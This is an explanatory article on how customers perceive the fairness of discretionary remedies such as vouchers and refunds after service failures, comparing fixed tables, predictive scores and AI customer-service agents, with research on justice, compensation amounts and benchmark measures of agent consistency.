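# Perceived fairness when AI systems decide discretionary customer remedies and compensation

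## Discretionary remedies and how AI systems decide them

A discretionary remedy is a refund, credit, voucher or other benefit that a company may give a customer after something goes wrong, even though neither law nor contract requires it. For example, an airline might give miles after a long delay, or a hotel might reduce the bill after a noisy night. These remedies are part of service recovery, which is everything a company does to put a service failure right, including apology, explanation, repair and compensation. A service failure occurs when a company delivers less than the customer was entitled to expect.

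Companies used to leave most of these decisions to employees and their managers. They now hand a growing share to software, some of which can pay the customer without anyone at the company looking at the case. Apart from rules against discrimination, the law leaves companies largely free to choose who gets how much, and people disagree about what should guide the choice. Some think customers who suffered the same failure should get the same remedy. Others would give more to the most profitable customers, or to those the failure hurt most. Still others think companies should publish a range for each kind of failure and give whoever decides only limited room within it.

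### What a company owes and what it gives by choice

Suppose an airline cancels a 1,200 km flight from Prague on the morning of departure, for a reason within its control. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2004) sets out what it owes. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority explains that passengers can choose between a refund within seven days and re-routing to their destination. The airline must also provide meals, and a hotel room if the replacement flight leaves the next day. In addition, it owes cash compensation of €250 for flights under 1,500 km, €400 up to 3,500 km and €600 beyond that, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes landmark agreement on revised air passenger rights* (2026). So a passenger who takes a replacement flight that evening has a legal claim to meals and €250. If the airline then emails her a €50 voucher (an invented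 figure) for a future trip, the voucher is a discretionary remedy, because no rule requires the airline to offer it.

In the United States, the Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024) requires an automatic refund when an airline cancels a flight and the passenger turns down the alternatives. The refund is due within 7 business days for card payments and 20 calendar days for other forms of payment. A passenger who accepts the replacement flight has no federal right to cash compensation for the lost day. The department proposed requiring such compensation, along with meals and overnight lodging, but later dropped the proposal, CX Dive reported. Compensation that an airline owes in Prague is therefore discretionary in Chicago, unless the airline has promised it in its contract.

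A voucher can be discretionary or can settle a debt the airline owes. Under a US statute summarised by the US Department of Transportation (2024), the airline owes the full refund only if the passenger does not accept rebooking, a voucher or some other compensation instead. A voucher is therefore discretionary only when the airline offers it on top of the refund, not when the passenger takes it in place of one.

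The company usually makes the first decision about what it owes a customer. European airlines, for example, need not pay compensation when extraordinary circumstances caused a cancellation. A reform that the EU adopted in 2026 keeps the compensation amounts and will require airlines to tell passengers about their rights within 96 hours. SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026) objects that this duty covers only disruptions for which the airline accepts that compensation may be due. SkyRefund makes money from compensation claims and so has an interest in this objection, but it still matters for automation. If software wrongly attributes a cancellation to extraordinary circumstances and then offers a voucher, it makes compensation that the passenger was owed look like a favour.

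### Perceived fairness

Perceived fairness is how fair a decision seems to the people it affects. It differs from legality and from statistical standards, such as whether two groups of customers receive the same amount on average. In the Prague example, a voucher of any amount, or none at all, would be lawful, but the passenger may still find €50 insulting.

Researchers divide perceived fairness into three kinds of justice. Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of the outcome, which here is what the customer receives. An airline passenger might consider whether €50 is reasonable for a lost day and whether the man in the next seat got €100. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how the company reached its decision, including whether anyone checked the facts and whether the passenger could give her side. Interactional justice is the perceived fairness of how the company dealt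 with her, both in the respect it showed (the interpersonal part) and the explanation it gave (the informational part). Studies of complaints have tried to measure how much each kind contributes to customer satisfaction.

What makes an outcome fair depends on the rule for dividing things up. The psychologist Morton Deutsch distinguished three in 1975:

- Equity: people receive in proportion to what they contribute.
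- Equality: everyone receives the same.
- Need: those who need most receive most.

Equity is especially hard to define for remedies because a passenger's contribution could be the fare she paid for this flight or everything she has spent with the airline over ten years. The two measures can lead to very different vouchers.

For procedures, the usual starting point is a list of six rules that another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, published in 1980:

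- Consistency: apply the same procedure to everyone, and keep to it over time.
- Bias suppression: keep the decider's self-interest and prejudices out of the decision.
- Accuracy: rely on good information.
- Correctability: provide a way to change a wrong decision.
- Representativeness: take account of the concerns of the people affected.
- Ethicality: respect basic moral standards.

Leventhal's consistency rule concerns the procedure. Applied to remedies, consistency means giving the same remedy to customers whose cases are alike in the ways that are relevant under the policy. If loyalty status is relevant, an airline can pay one passenger twice as much as another for an identical delay and still be consistent.

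### Three ways to automate a remedy

The oldest method is a fixed table in which managers list a remedy for each kind of failure. When a flight lands late, software takes the cause and length of the delay from the operations record, finds the matching row and sends the passengers the remedy listed there. EU flight compensation also follows a small table, which sets an amount in euros for each range of flight distances.

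The travel blogger Klint (2020), in *United Tightening Proactive Delay Compensation*, described what United Airlines called its "delay compensation matrix", which set discretionary remedies for delayed passengers. A long enough delay from a mechanical fault or a crew problem triggered an email to everyone on board, with a link to a page where they could choose either credit toward a future flight or miles. Weather delays did not trigger an offer. The amounts varied with the passenger's status in United's loyalty programme, so a fixed table does not guarantee equal treatment.

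In December 2019 United told its staff that it would stop sending these emails for delays under six hours. Previously, some delays of three or four hours had triggered them. Gate agents and flight attendants could still give compensation on the spot through an app. A United spokesperson presented this as a way to make service decisions more personal. Klint took it to mean that on many flights passengers would now get compensation only if they knew to ask.

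A predictive score puts an estimate about the customer where the table has a row. The company gathers records of past customers: what they bought, what went wrong, what remedy they received and whether they came back. It fits a statistical model to those records, to predict something it cares about, such as whether a customer will leave. When a new case arrives, software runs the customer's record through the model and converts the resulting number into a remedy by a cut-off or a formula. One such formula uses customer value, the profit a company expects from a customer in future. It offers a voucher when

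(fall in the chance of leaving) × (customer value) > (cost of the voucher).

In an invented example, a €50 voucher lowers the chance that a customer leaves from 20% to 15%. If the customer is worth €2,000 in future profit, the company gains 0.05 × €2,000 = €100, so it sends the voucher. If the customer is worth €300, the gain is only €15, less than the voucher costs, so the company doesn't send it, even if the two customers sat side by side on the same flight. The severity of the failure matters only insofar as it changes the customer's chance of leaving.

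The left-hand term is also harder to estimate than it looks, because a model that predicts which customers will leave does not predict which ones would stay if they received a voucher. To estimate that, the company needs to compare similar customers who did and did not receive one, ideally after giving vouchers out at random for a while.

The newest method is an AI agent, software that handles a customer's case and can take actions such as issuing a refund. Current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that generates text in response to its input. The company writes its policy in ordinary prose and includes it in that input. It also supplies tools, small programs that do things like look up a booking or send a voucher. At each turn the model either writes to the customer or calls a tool, and the tool's result becomes part of the input for the next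 turn.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents using an invented airline with a policy on goodwill gestures. The agent must never raise the subject of compensation itself. A customer who complains about a cancelled flight and explicitly asks for compensation can receive a certificate worth $100 per passenger if they have silver or gold membership, travel insurance or a business-class seat. For a delayed flight, the certificate is worth $50 per passenger, and the customer must also want to change or cancel the booking. Regular members who fly economy without insurance get nothing.

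Under this policy, for example, a passenger might write that the airline cancelled her flight and ask for compensation. The agent asks for her customer and reservation numbers and calls tools to fetch her profile and booking. It confirms the cancellation, sees that she is a silver member with two passengers on her booking, calculates $100 for each passenger, and calls the tool that sends a $200 certificate.

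The tools enforce some of the airline's rules, and others appear only in the written policy. If the agent tries to use a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the cancellation tool does not check whether the fare rules allow a cancellation, so the model must apply those rules itself. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the input of GPT-4o, the strongest model in their test, its success rate on airline tasks fell from 33% to 11%. On retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61% to 57%.

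Unlike a table, a language model may not return the same answer every time, since small differences in a conversation can change what it does. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task repeatedly and estimated the chance that *k* runs would all end correctly. If *c* of *n* runs were correct, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. For example, six correct runs out of eight give 15/28, or about 54%, for *k* = 2. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight of eight runs was below 25%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these scores are out of date. The measure is still useful, but it rewards consistency only when the answers are correct, so an agent that made the same mistake with every customer would score zero.

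Commercial AI agents have meanwhile moved from helping employees with refunds to issuing refunds themselves. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells other companies a customer-service system called Amazon Connect. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) described AI agents that pulled up the order history, calculated the refund and started the return while an employee dealt with the customer. On 30 November 2026, AWS announced a release in which the software can also complete the refund, as PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported.

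*Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a feature called Resolutions. When a customer receives the wrong item, the AI agent verifies the order, confirms the mistake, generates a return address and issues the refund. According to AWS, the agent passes the case to a person only when the transaction exceeds the company's pre-approved refund limit or the case calls for human judgment.

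AWS's example concerns a debt, since a customer who receives the wrong item can normally get a refund. The same system could also pay a goodwill credit, but there the two grounds for involving a person differ. Software can enforce a limit exactly because it is a number, whereas either the company must decide in advance which cases call for judgment, when it writes the policy, or the model must decide during the conversation. A request for a €40 credit from someone in great distress would be below almost any limit, so no employee will see it unless someone has foreseen such a case or the model detects it, even if the customer has a right to reach a person. There is also pressure to reduce handovers, as the release includes tools that, according to Wheatley, help companies find the agents that force too many of them.

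Companies can combine the methods. A written policy may contain a table, as with the $100 and $50 certificates, and an agent may use a score lookup as one of its tools. The new Amazon release also has a predictive part, which uses a customer's sales, billing and support records and current activity on the company's website. According to Wheatley, it predicts why the customer is getting in touch and can start a return before the customer asks for one. Predicting the size of a goodwill payment would be a different task, though it would use much of the same data.

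### Ana, Ben and Chloe

In an invented case that illustrates the disagreements, an airline cancels a flight and pays every passenger what law and contract require, so anything more is a discretionary remedy. Ana rarely flies and missed a funeral because of the cancellation. Ben holds the airline's top loyalty status, arrived four hours late and complains firmly. Chloe rarely flies, also arrived four hours late and asks for nothing.

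The airline has Ben's status and the length of both delays on record before anyone writes in. The funeral is not on record, and the airline will probably learn of it only from Ana, whose word it may or may not want to check. Ben and Chloe differ in both status and complaint, so a gap between their remedies could come from either. Ana and Chloe are much the same kind of customer to the airline, but Ana lost something she cannot get back because of the cancellation.

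A table based on cause and delay treats Ben and Chloe the same unless it also has a loyalty column like United's. A score based on customer value would reflect Ben's years of flying, but it would reflect the funeral only if the airline had recorded such losses for past customers and included them in the model's data. Under the policy that Yao and colleagues wrote for their test, Ben qualifies for a $100 certificate once he asks for compensation. Ana does not qualify if she flew economy without insurance, whatever she tells the agent about her day. Chloe never writes, so the agent has no request to consider.

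## What makes a remedy feel fair after a service failure

Since the early 1980s, marketing researchers have studied how customers react to complaint handling. Nearly all of their evidence concerns remedies that came from people, or that participants imagined coming from people. Supporters of every view about discretionary remedies cite this evidence, but the results depend a good deal on whether researchers asked about real or hypothetical complaints.

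### Two ways to study complaints

In *Customer Evaluations of Service Complaint Experiences*, Tax, Brown and Chandrashekaran (1998) asked customers in several industries about complaints they had recently made. Most were dissatisfied with how the company had responded. Customers who thought the outcome, the procedure or their treatment was fairer were more satisfied. Satisfied complainants also trusted the company more and felt more committed to it.

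Tax and colleagues describe a fair procedure as one that is easy to reach, flexible and quick, and that gives the complainant some control over the result. This differs quite a bit from Leventhal's six rules. Speed and ease of access are conveniences, and flexibility can conflict with consistency, which is one of the six. So when studies of complaints find that procedural justice matters, they often show that customers like a fast and accommodating process, which is poor evidence that customers want everyone to go through the same process.

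Smith, Bolton and Wagner (1998), in *A Model of Customer Satisfaction with Service Encounters Involving Failure and Recovery*, used experiments instead. Their participants were also customers, but they responded to short scenarios describing a failure and what the company did about it. The researchers varied the type and size of the failure and four features of the response: how much compensation the company gave, how fast it acted, whether it apologised, and whether it acted without waiting for a complaint.

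These features correspond roughly to the three kinds of justice. Compensation is an outcome, so it bears mainly on distributive justice. Speed is part of procedural justice. Apologizing and making an unprompted offer are ways of treating the customer well, so they fall under interactional justice. The policy that Yao and colleagues wrote for their invented airline rules out unprompted offers.

The correspondence is loose, however. Gelbrich and Roschk (2011) report in *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses* that Smith and colleagues found compensation also raised interactional justice. Gelbrich and Roschk count an apology as a form of compensation, because customers can lose face or self-esteem after a failure and an apology restores some of it.

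### Which kind of justice matters most

*A meta-analysis of satisfaction with complaint handling in services* (Orsingher, Valentini and de Angelis, 2009) pooled results from 60 samples in 50 papers. Satisfaction with how the company handled the complaint had an average correlation of 0.65 with distributive justice, 0.52 with interactional justice and 0.45 with procedural justice. Individual studies varied widely, with correlations for distributive justice ranging from 0.06 to 0.97.

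Customers who find the outcome fair tend to find everything else fair too, so these correlations overlap. Orsingher and colleagues separated them by estimating path coefficients, which give the change in satisfaction, in standard deviations, when one kind of justice rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same. Gelbrich and Roschk did the same with 87 studies and 28,826 participants, and separately examined satisfaction with the company as a whole.

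| Kind of justice | Satisfaction with complaint handling (Orsingher and colleagues) | Satisfaction with complaint handling (Gelbrich and Roschk) | Satisfaction with the company overall (Gelbrich and Roschk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Interactional | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Procedural | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Distributive justice clearly has the largest effect on satisfaction with how a complaint is handled. Orsingher and colleagues also found significant effects for the other two kinds of justice, whereas Gelbrich and Roschk's estimates for those two, 0.12 and 0.11, were not statistically significant. Much of this difference comes from the sample sizes they assumed when testing their models. Orsingher and colleagues used 3,214 people and Gelbrich and Roschk used 241, and a small effect is much easier to detect in the larger sample.

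Interactional justice has the largest coefficient for satisfaction with the company overall, though its lead over distributive justice could be due to chance. Customers' intention to stay depends more on this overall satisfaction (0.56) than on satisfaction with how the company handled the complaint (0.30). Whether they recommend the company to others depends more on satisfaction with the complaint handling (0.53, compared with 0.20 for overall satisfaction).

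Gelbrich and Roschk also traced the chain one step further back, to what the company did. Compensation had a coefficient of 0.53 for distributive justice, 0.45 for interactional justice and 0.12 for procedural justice. Multiplying each by that kind of justice's effect on satisfaction with the complaint, and adding the products, gives the total effect of compensation:

0.53 × 0.54 + 0.45 × 0.12 + 0.12 × 0.11 ≈ 0.35.

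The corresponding totals are 0.26 for smooth and prompt procedures and 0.20 for friendly, attentive employees. Compensation is therefore the most effective way to settle the complaint. For satisfaction with the company overall, the three are almost level, at 0.38 for compensation, 0.36 for procedures and 0.34 for employees. An airline that pays generously but is slow and curt therefore misses much of the overall satisfaction it could have gained.

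In a later meta-analysis of customers' emotions, Valentini, Orsingher and Polyakova concluded that monetary compensation was the only remedy that weakened negative feelings. Clear information about the waiting time and the steps involved could strengthen positive ones.

The low figures for procedural justice are harder to interpret. Gelbrich and Roschk suggest that customers rarely see how a company decides and can only guess from what happens at the counter. If so, the effect may be small because customers had nothing to judge, and they might care more about a procedure they could see. Customers may also not distinguish between the three kinds of justice. Their ratings of any two correlate at about 0.6, and someone who receives a large refund may remember the employee as kinder because of it. The finding that compensation matters most is fairly secure, but the exact split between courtesy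 and procedure remains uncertain.

### How much is enough

*How much compensation should a firm offer for a flawed service* (Gelbrich, Gäthke and Grégoire, 2015) tested how customer satisfaction changes with compensation, using eleven amounts from nothing to 200% of the customer's loss in steps of 20%. Each participant saw only one amount. *How much compensation is too much* (Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2017) describes that study's results above full reimbursement. Customers were more satisfied with slightly more than their loss than with exactly their loss, but further increases added less and less. For customers who had rejected the flawed service, the fitted curve turned down at the highest amounts, although the actual averages looked more like a plateau.

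To find out which it was, Haesevoets and colleagues tested larger payments. They asked 192 Americans to imagine that a new $100 vacuum cleaner didn't work and that the shop gave them $100, $150, $300 or $500. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to shop there again and recommend it.

| Payment | Average loyalty |
|---|---|
| $100 | 4.38 |
| $150 | 5.30 |
| $300 | 5.70 |
| $500 | 5.22 |

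Raising the payment from $100 to $150 made a significant difference. The three larger payments did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment supports a plateau, and the shop would have spent another $350 per customer without a significant gain.

Haesevoets and colleagues then ran three studies in which the same people judged many amounts. In one, 19 students compared refunds for a broken €100 camera two at a time, from a set of 21 amounts between €100 and €200. Across the four studies, loyalty rose up to about 150% of the price and eventually fell. The decline may have appeared here because people notice differences more when they see the options side by side. Customers normally see only one offer, unless they hear what others received, so the plateau is probably the better guide to practice.

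The averages also combine two different responses. Most participants became more loyal as the payment grew, though each increase added less, but a minority liked the shop less with every euro above the price. Haesevoets and colleagues had expected that some customers might feel guilty or indebted when they receive more than they think they deserve. The response may also depend on the customer's relationship with the company. *How a firm's best versus normal customers react to compensation* (Gelbrich, Gäthke and Grégoire, 2016) reports that the gains taper off less for customers with strong ties to the company.

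Other evidence suggests that the best amount is less than full reimbursement. *How much is enough* (Kenesei and Kolos, 2026) cites the 2015 experiments, which found an optimum of 70–80%, and a Swedish study in which participants wanted an average of 1,200 kronor back out of 1,500, or 80%. One possible reason is that customers may still have received part of what they paid for, like a diner who eats a cold dish instead of sending it back.

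These percentages are hard to apply to discretionary remedies. A buyer can often claim the $100 price of a faulty vacuum cleaner by law, and then only the amount above $100 is discretionary. The percentages are even harder to apply to the Prague passenger. If her ticket cost €100 (an invented figure), the €250 that the airline owes her is already 250% of the price, and a further €50 would fall on the flat part of the curve. But the fare is a poor measure of what a lost day was worth to her, and the compensation may still be well short of 100% of that loss.

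### Matching the remedy to the loss

Whether a remedy feels fair depends on its type as well as its amount, because customers lose different things. In 2014 Holger Roschk and Katja Gelbrich defined monetary compensation as a resource that makes up for one the customer lost through the company's failure, and *Service robot failure* (Bruder and Paul, 2026) uses the same definition. It leads to what researchers call the matching hypothesis, that a remedy works best when it is the same kind of thing as the loss. Someone who was overcharged wants money, but a discount doesn't replace the time, and perhaps dignity, that a customer loses when a waiter ignores them for an hour.

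The idea comes from resource exchange theory, which holds that people prefer to exchange resources of the same kind. Kenesei and Kolos apply it to two kinds of service failure. In an outcome failure, the company doesn't deliver the core service, such as when a dry cleaner stains a coat. In a process failure, it delivers the service badly, such as after a long wait. Earlier research they cite found that customers wanted something tangible after an outcome failure and were more satisfied with an apology or similar gesture after a process failure.

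The pooled data show the same pattern. When the failure had cost the customer money, Gelbrich and Roschk found a coefficient of 0.58 between distributive justice and satisfaction with the complaint handling, and no link between interactional justice and satisfaction. When it had not, the coefficient was 0.37 for distributive justice and 0.25 for interactional justice. Only seven samples dealt with financial losses and six with other losses, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their exact size.

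Matching has limits because offering money can cancel the benefit of other recovery efforts. In Bruder and Paul's five studies of restaurant robots that made mistakes, a humanlike voice improved customers' evaluations only when the robot offered no money.

The form of compensation matters too. Drawing on earlier studies, Kenesei and Kolos argue that customers value cash well above a discount on a future purchase because they have the cash now. Ben flies constantly, so a €50 voucher may be worth nearly as much to him as €50 in cash. Ana rarely flies and may never use the voucher, and the airline can't compensate her in kind for the funeral she missed.

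### What changes the amount people expect

In four experiments with 163 to 310 participants each, Kenesei and Kolos described a service failure to people in Hungary and asked how much compensation they would expect, as a percentage of the price. Researchers usually choose an amount and measure satisfaction with it.

The refund students expected depended heavily on the type of failure. In scenarios about a hairdresser, a class, a dry cleaner and a bookkeeper, they expected an average of 62% back when the service itself went wrong and 37% when they had to wait 40 minutes. They expected the most, 77%, for botched haircuts and stained clothes, where the damage is plain to see, and 47% for an unproductive class or wrongly completed paperwork.

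Another experiment concerned a taxi that got to the airport late. The researchers varied what happened to the passenger afterwards and who was to blame. Either the driver had failed to take another route, or the driver had tried and met traffic jams all over the city. The averages, as a percentage of the taxi fare, were:

| Consequence for the passenger | Driver at fault | Driver not at fault |
|---|---|---|
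| Caught the flight | 30% | 34% |
| Missed it, rebooked free of charge | 63% | 33% |
| Missed it, paid to rebook | 107% | 56% |

Blame made no real difference to the compensation participants expected when the passenger caught the flight, but it roughly doubled that amount when there was a serious loss. The taxi was late in every version, so severity here refers to the consequences of the delay. An operations record that shows only the length of the delay would not distinguish between these passengers. Even in the worst case, participants asked for only slightly more than the fare, which would rarely pay for a new flight. They may not have held the driver responsible for the whole loss, or a question phrased as a percentage of the price may have kept their answers near 100%.

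The employee's manner mattered less. In a restaurant scenario with slow service, participants expected 43% of the bill back from a rude waiter, 31% from a correct but detached one and 29% from a warm one. The last two figures are statistically indistinguishable, so rudeness raised the compensation participants expected, but warmth beyond ordinary correctness did not lower it. In a second restaurant experiment, participants expected 38% back from an arrogant waiter and 31% from one who apologised sincerely. Severity had a much larger effect in the same experiment. Participants expected 21% back after a long wait, and 48% if they had also lost their booked table and sat in a noisy room.

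It made no significant difference overall whether people answered in percentages or in forints. It did with the rude waiter, where they wanted 50% when they answered in percentages and the equivalent of 36% when they named a sum. Kenesei and Kolos conclude in their discussion that naming a sum raises demands, which is the opposite of what their averages show. These results are a poor basis for deciding how a company should word its offers.

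The amount customers expect can also differ from the amount they think is fair. Customers used to stingy airlines may expect nothing and still think they deserve €100.

### What scenarios leave out

Scenarios let researchers assign people to conditions at random, so a difference in answers must come from the difference in the text or from chance. Surveys of real complaints lack this control and rely on memory. But a scenario takes a minute to read, and the participant has not missed a flight, waited on hold or argued with anyone.

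Gelbrich and Roschk's data suggest that this biases the results towards money. Distributive justice had a coefficient of 0.52 for satisfaction with the company overall in experiments, against 0.21 in surveys. The coefficient for procedural justice was zero in experiments and 0.35 in surveys. A plausible reason is that a refund is as clear in a written description as in real life, whereas reading about a tedious procedure doesn't convey what it is like to go through one. Students might also account for part of the gap. They took part in experiments more often than in surveys, and their coefficient for distributive justice was 0.46 for satisfaction with the company overall, against 0.26 for other participants.

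Orsingher and colleagues found no significant difference between scenarios and surveys, but they compared average effects across all the relationships in their data. That test could miss a method that inflates the effect of money and shrinks the effect of procedure, because the two errors would partly cancel out.

Participants in scenario studies also have no money at stake. They gain nothing by saying they would expect 80% of the bill instead of 43%, and lose nothing by saying 10%. Real customers have to decide whether complaining is worth the trouble, and some who complain exaggerate. The facts in a scenario are also settled in advance. Participants in the taxi experiment read whether the driver was to blame, but a real passenger and a real company may disagree about that.

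Pizzi, Forti and colleagues (2008), in *Antecedents and Consequences of Service Recovery Process in Experimental Studies*, pooled only experiments and again found that distributive justice ranked first, but procedural justice ranked second. Few researchers have repeated these experiments closely enough to check them. Pizzi, Forti and colleagues blamed this on the pursuit of originality and warned that the lack of replication leaves the estimated effects vulnerable.

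Finally, most of this research measures what people intend to do. Someone who has just read about a generous refund can easily tick a box saying she would come back. To decide whether a €50 voucher pays for itself, an airline needs to know how many customers actually return, which requires tracking customers after real failures.

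## The case for equal remedies for equal failures

Under equal treatment, the simplest of the four views of discretionary remedies, customers who suffered the same failure should get the same remedy, whoever they are. In the running example, the airline would pay Ana, Ben and Chloe $75 each (an invented figure) without waiting for them to ask.

The airline let all three passengers down in the same way when it cancelled the flight. If it pays $75 to make up for that, the reason for paying applies equally to each of them, and anyone who gets less can fairly ask why.

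When employees have discretion over remedies, what a customer gets can depend on things unrelated to how badly the company performed. When United left more of its compensation to gate agents and flight attendants, for example, a remedy could depend on who was on duty and whether a passenger approached them. Complaining takes time and confidence, and it is harder in a foreign language. An employee's prejudices, including racial ones, can also affect the amount.

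Software can apply one rule to everyone. If the cancellation in the operations record triggers the payment, Chloe gets her $75 even though she never complains, and Ben gets no more for complaining firmly. Some customers may welcome an algorithm for this reason, since personal dislike can't affect its decision. Two passengers on the same flight can also easily check that the rule was applied equally by comparing their emails.

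Supporters of equal remedies think a remedy should depend only on the failure, for example on its cause and how long it lasted. They do not consider consistency enough, because a company that bases remedies on loyalty status can also be consistent.

Anyone who wants equal remedies still has to decide what to equalise. A hypothetical $75 payment is half of a $150 fare but a twelfth of a $900 fare. Paying everyone the same share of their fare would give more money to passengers who paid more. EU flight compensation avoids this by basing amounts on flight distance, regardless of fare.

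### Knowing that everyone gets the same

Passengers on a cancelled flight can compare what they are offered while they are still at the gate. In *The Effect of Compensation Size on Recovery Satisfaction after Group Service Failures*, Albrecht, Schäfers and colleagues (2019) tested whether it helps to tell customers that everyone affected will get the same amount.

In the first experiment, 394 German students imagined staying in a €60 hotel room and being woken at 4:30 a.m., along with other guests, by noise from breakfast preparations. The hotel's letter of apology offered compensation either to "all affected customers" or as "a personal compensation", in seven amounts from nothing to the full €60. The second experiment gave 581 members of an online panel a similar scenario, in which the pool was closed and most of the gym equipment was out of order during a €450 stay.

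In both experiments, satisfaction climbed quickly as the amount rose from zero and then levelled off, sooner when participants knew that everyone would get the same. Participants were more satisfied with the shared offer than the personal one at a third of the price in the first experiment and at a sixth in the second. At half and two-thirds of the price, presenting the offer as shared or personal made no difference. At five-sixths, participants in the second experiment were more satisfied with the personal offer.

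The difference between the two curves is fairly secure, since it appeared in both experiments. The exact crossing points are less secure, because Albrecht and colleagues compared the wordings at each amount only as a follow-up to their main analysis, and neither low-amount result appeared at the same percentage in the other experiment. They also excluded 102 people from the first experiment, about a fifth of the sample, who could not correctly say who would receive the money. Real customers could overlook the wording just as easily, so a company that wants the benefit would have to make it prominent.

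For a modest payment like $75, these results favour equal treatment. For a hypothetical $225 ticket, that is a third of the price, and telling people that everyone gets the same helped with payments of about that size. Equal payments can still be more expensive, since, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, giving a few customers €100 each might cost less than giving many customers €25 each.

They also cite earlier research by Zhou and colleagues that found money worked better when offered to the whole group, while an apology worked better when it was personal. An airline can easily do both by paying every passenger the same $75 and sending each one an apology that addresses their own journey.

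No guest in these experiments learned that another had received more, because all the guests in the shared condition received the same amount and those in the personal condition knew nothing about the others. We can therefore infer little from the results about how Chloe would react if Ben mentioned that he had received $150.

### Letting chance decide

A lottery also treats people alike in that everyone has the same odds, although they end up with different amounts. Nazifi, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Spinning the Wheel*, studied compensation that customers receive through a spin-the-wheel game.

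In a field study at a French retailer, research assistants approached customers queuing at the after-sales desk with problems such as wrong prices or expired products. Some customers got a €5 coupon. Others spun a wheel on a tablet that could pay €20, €5 or nothing, with an average payout of €5. Among customers who could choose between the two, 48% chose the wheel.

In a matched sample of 166 customers, average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 3.82 with the wheel and 3.83 with the fixed coupon. But the customers answered the questionnaire before they knew what they would receive, so the study measured how they felt about taking part in a lottery and can't show how they felt about losing one.

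Three online experiments, with 199, 551 and 242 participants, described a failure and then offered a remedy with or without the game. The remedy was the same in both versions of each situation. The averages below are satisfaction ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Situation | Remedy without a game | Same remedy through the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, minor failure, 20% off | 4.41 | 4.82 |
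| Restaurant, severe failure, 20% off | 3.17 | 1.93 |
| Gym closed for a month that cost $100, $80 back | 4.11 | 3.52 |
| Same closure, $100 back | 4.41 | 5.37 |
| Same closure, $120 back | 5.07 | 5.70 |
| Hotel mislaid theatre tickets, guest had time to spare | 4.43 | 5.36 |
| Hotel mislaid theatre tickets, guest already late for dinner | 4.05 | 3.23 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for the minor restaurant failure. When Nazifi and colleagues pooled all four studies, they found that the wheel raised satisfaction by 0.42 standard deviations in favourable conditions, such as a minor failure or full compensation, and lowered it by 0.43 in unfavourable ones.

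People seem to accept chance when little is at stake and the result is good. They dislike it when the failure was serious or the payout is too small, which is when a fair remedy matters most. The gains came from enjoyment of the game, with no clear sign that a sense of justice explained them. No customer or participant learned what anyone else had won, so this is only indirect evidence about whether people accept unequal amounts.

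If Ana's remedy for a missed funeral comes from a language model that may answer the same request differently tomorrow, it depends partly on chance, and nobody has told her this. Few people would openly ask her to accept a remedy chosen by lottery.

### How consistent AI agents are

A fixed table of remedies is consistent, but people who argue for equal remedies often assume that all software is. For AI agents, the best-known test is τ-bench (2024), for which Yao and colleagues invented an airline. A language model plays the customer, and when the conversation ends, software compares the airline's database with the state it should be in. If the policy allows a $200 certificate, the database must contain one for $200, however polite the conversation was.

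The test's measure of repeated success, known as pass^k, falls quickly as the number of attempts *k* rises, even for a good agent. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of being right eight times running is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

To be right eight times running 90% of the time, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of single attempts.

However, errors are often not independent. Suppose ten kinds of case are equally common, and an agent always handles nine of them correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. It gets 90% of cases right on one attempt, and the same 90% right on all of eight attempts. Two customers with the same case always get the same result from this agent, whereas an agent with random errors may pay one and refuse the other. That consistency is fairer, but it is worse for customers with the tenth kind of case in that trying again will never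 help them.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, added telecom support tasks in which customers must carry out some of the steps themselves. Agents did markedly worse when they had to guide someone. In March 2026 Sierra, which created τ-bench and builds customer-service agents for other businesses, announced *τ³-Bench*, which adds banking and voice tasks. Sierra reported that voice agents completed 26–38% of tasks under realistic conditions such as background noise and a poor connection, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they answer. The same policy could therefore produce different results for a customer who phones and one who types.

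Sierra's *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt. They do much worse on its banking test, where the agent has to search roughly 700 linked documents for the rules that apply. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 9.3% on four attempts in a row. By May, GPT-5.5 had raised these figures to 37.4% and 20.6%.

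If errors were independent, a 37.4% success rate would give a 2% chance of four successes in a row. The actual figure is about ten times higher, so GPT-5.5 must handle some tasks reliably and fail others nearly every time. Even when the agent received the relevant documents directly, the best success rate at launch was about 40%, so finding the right document is only part of the difficulty.

Since pass^k gives no credit for consistent mistakes, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

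(2*p* − 1)².

Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The overall score is the average across tasks.

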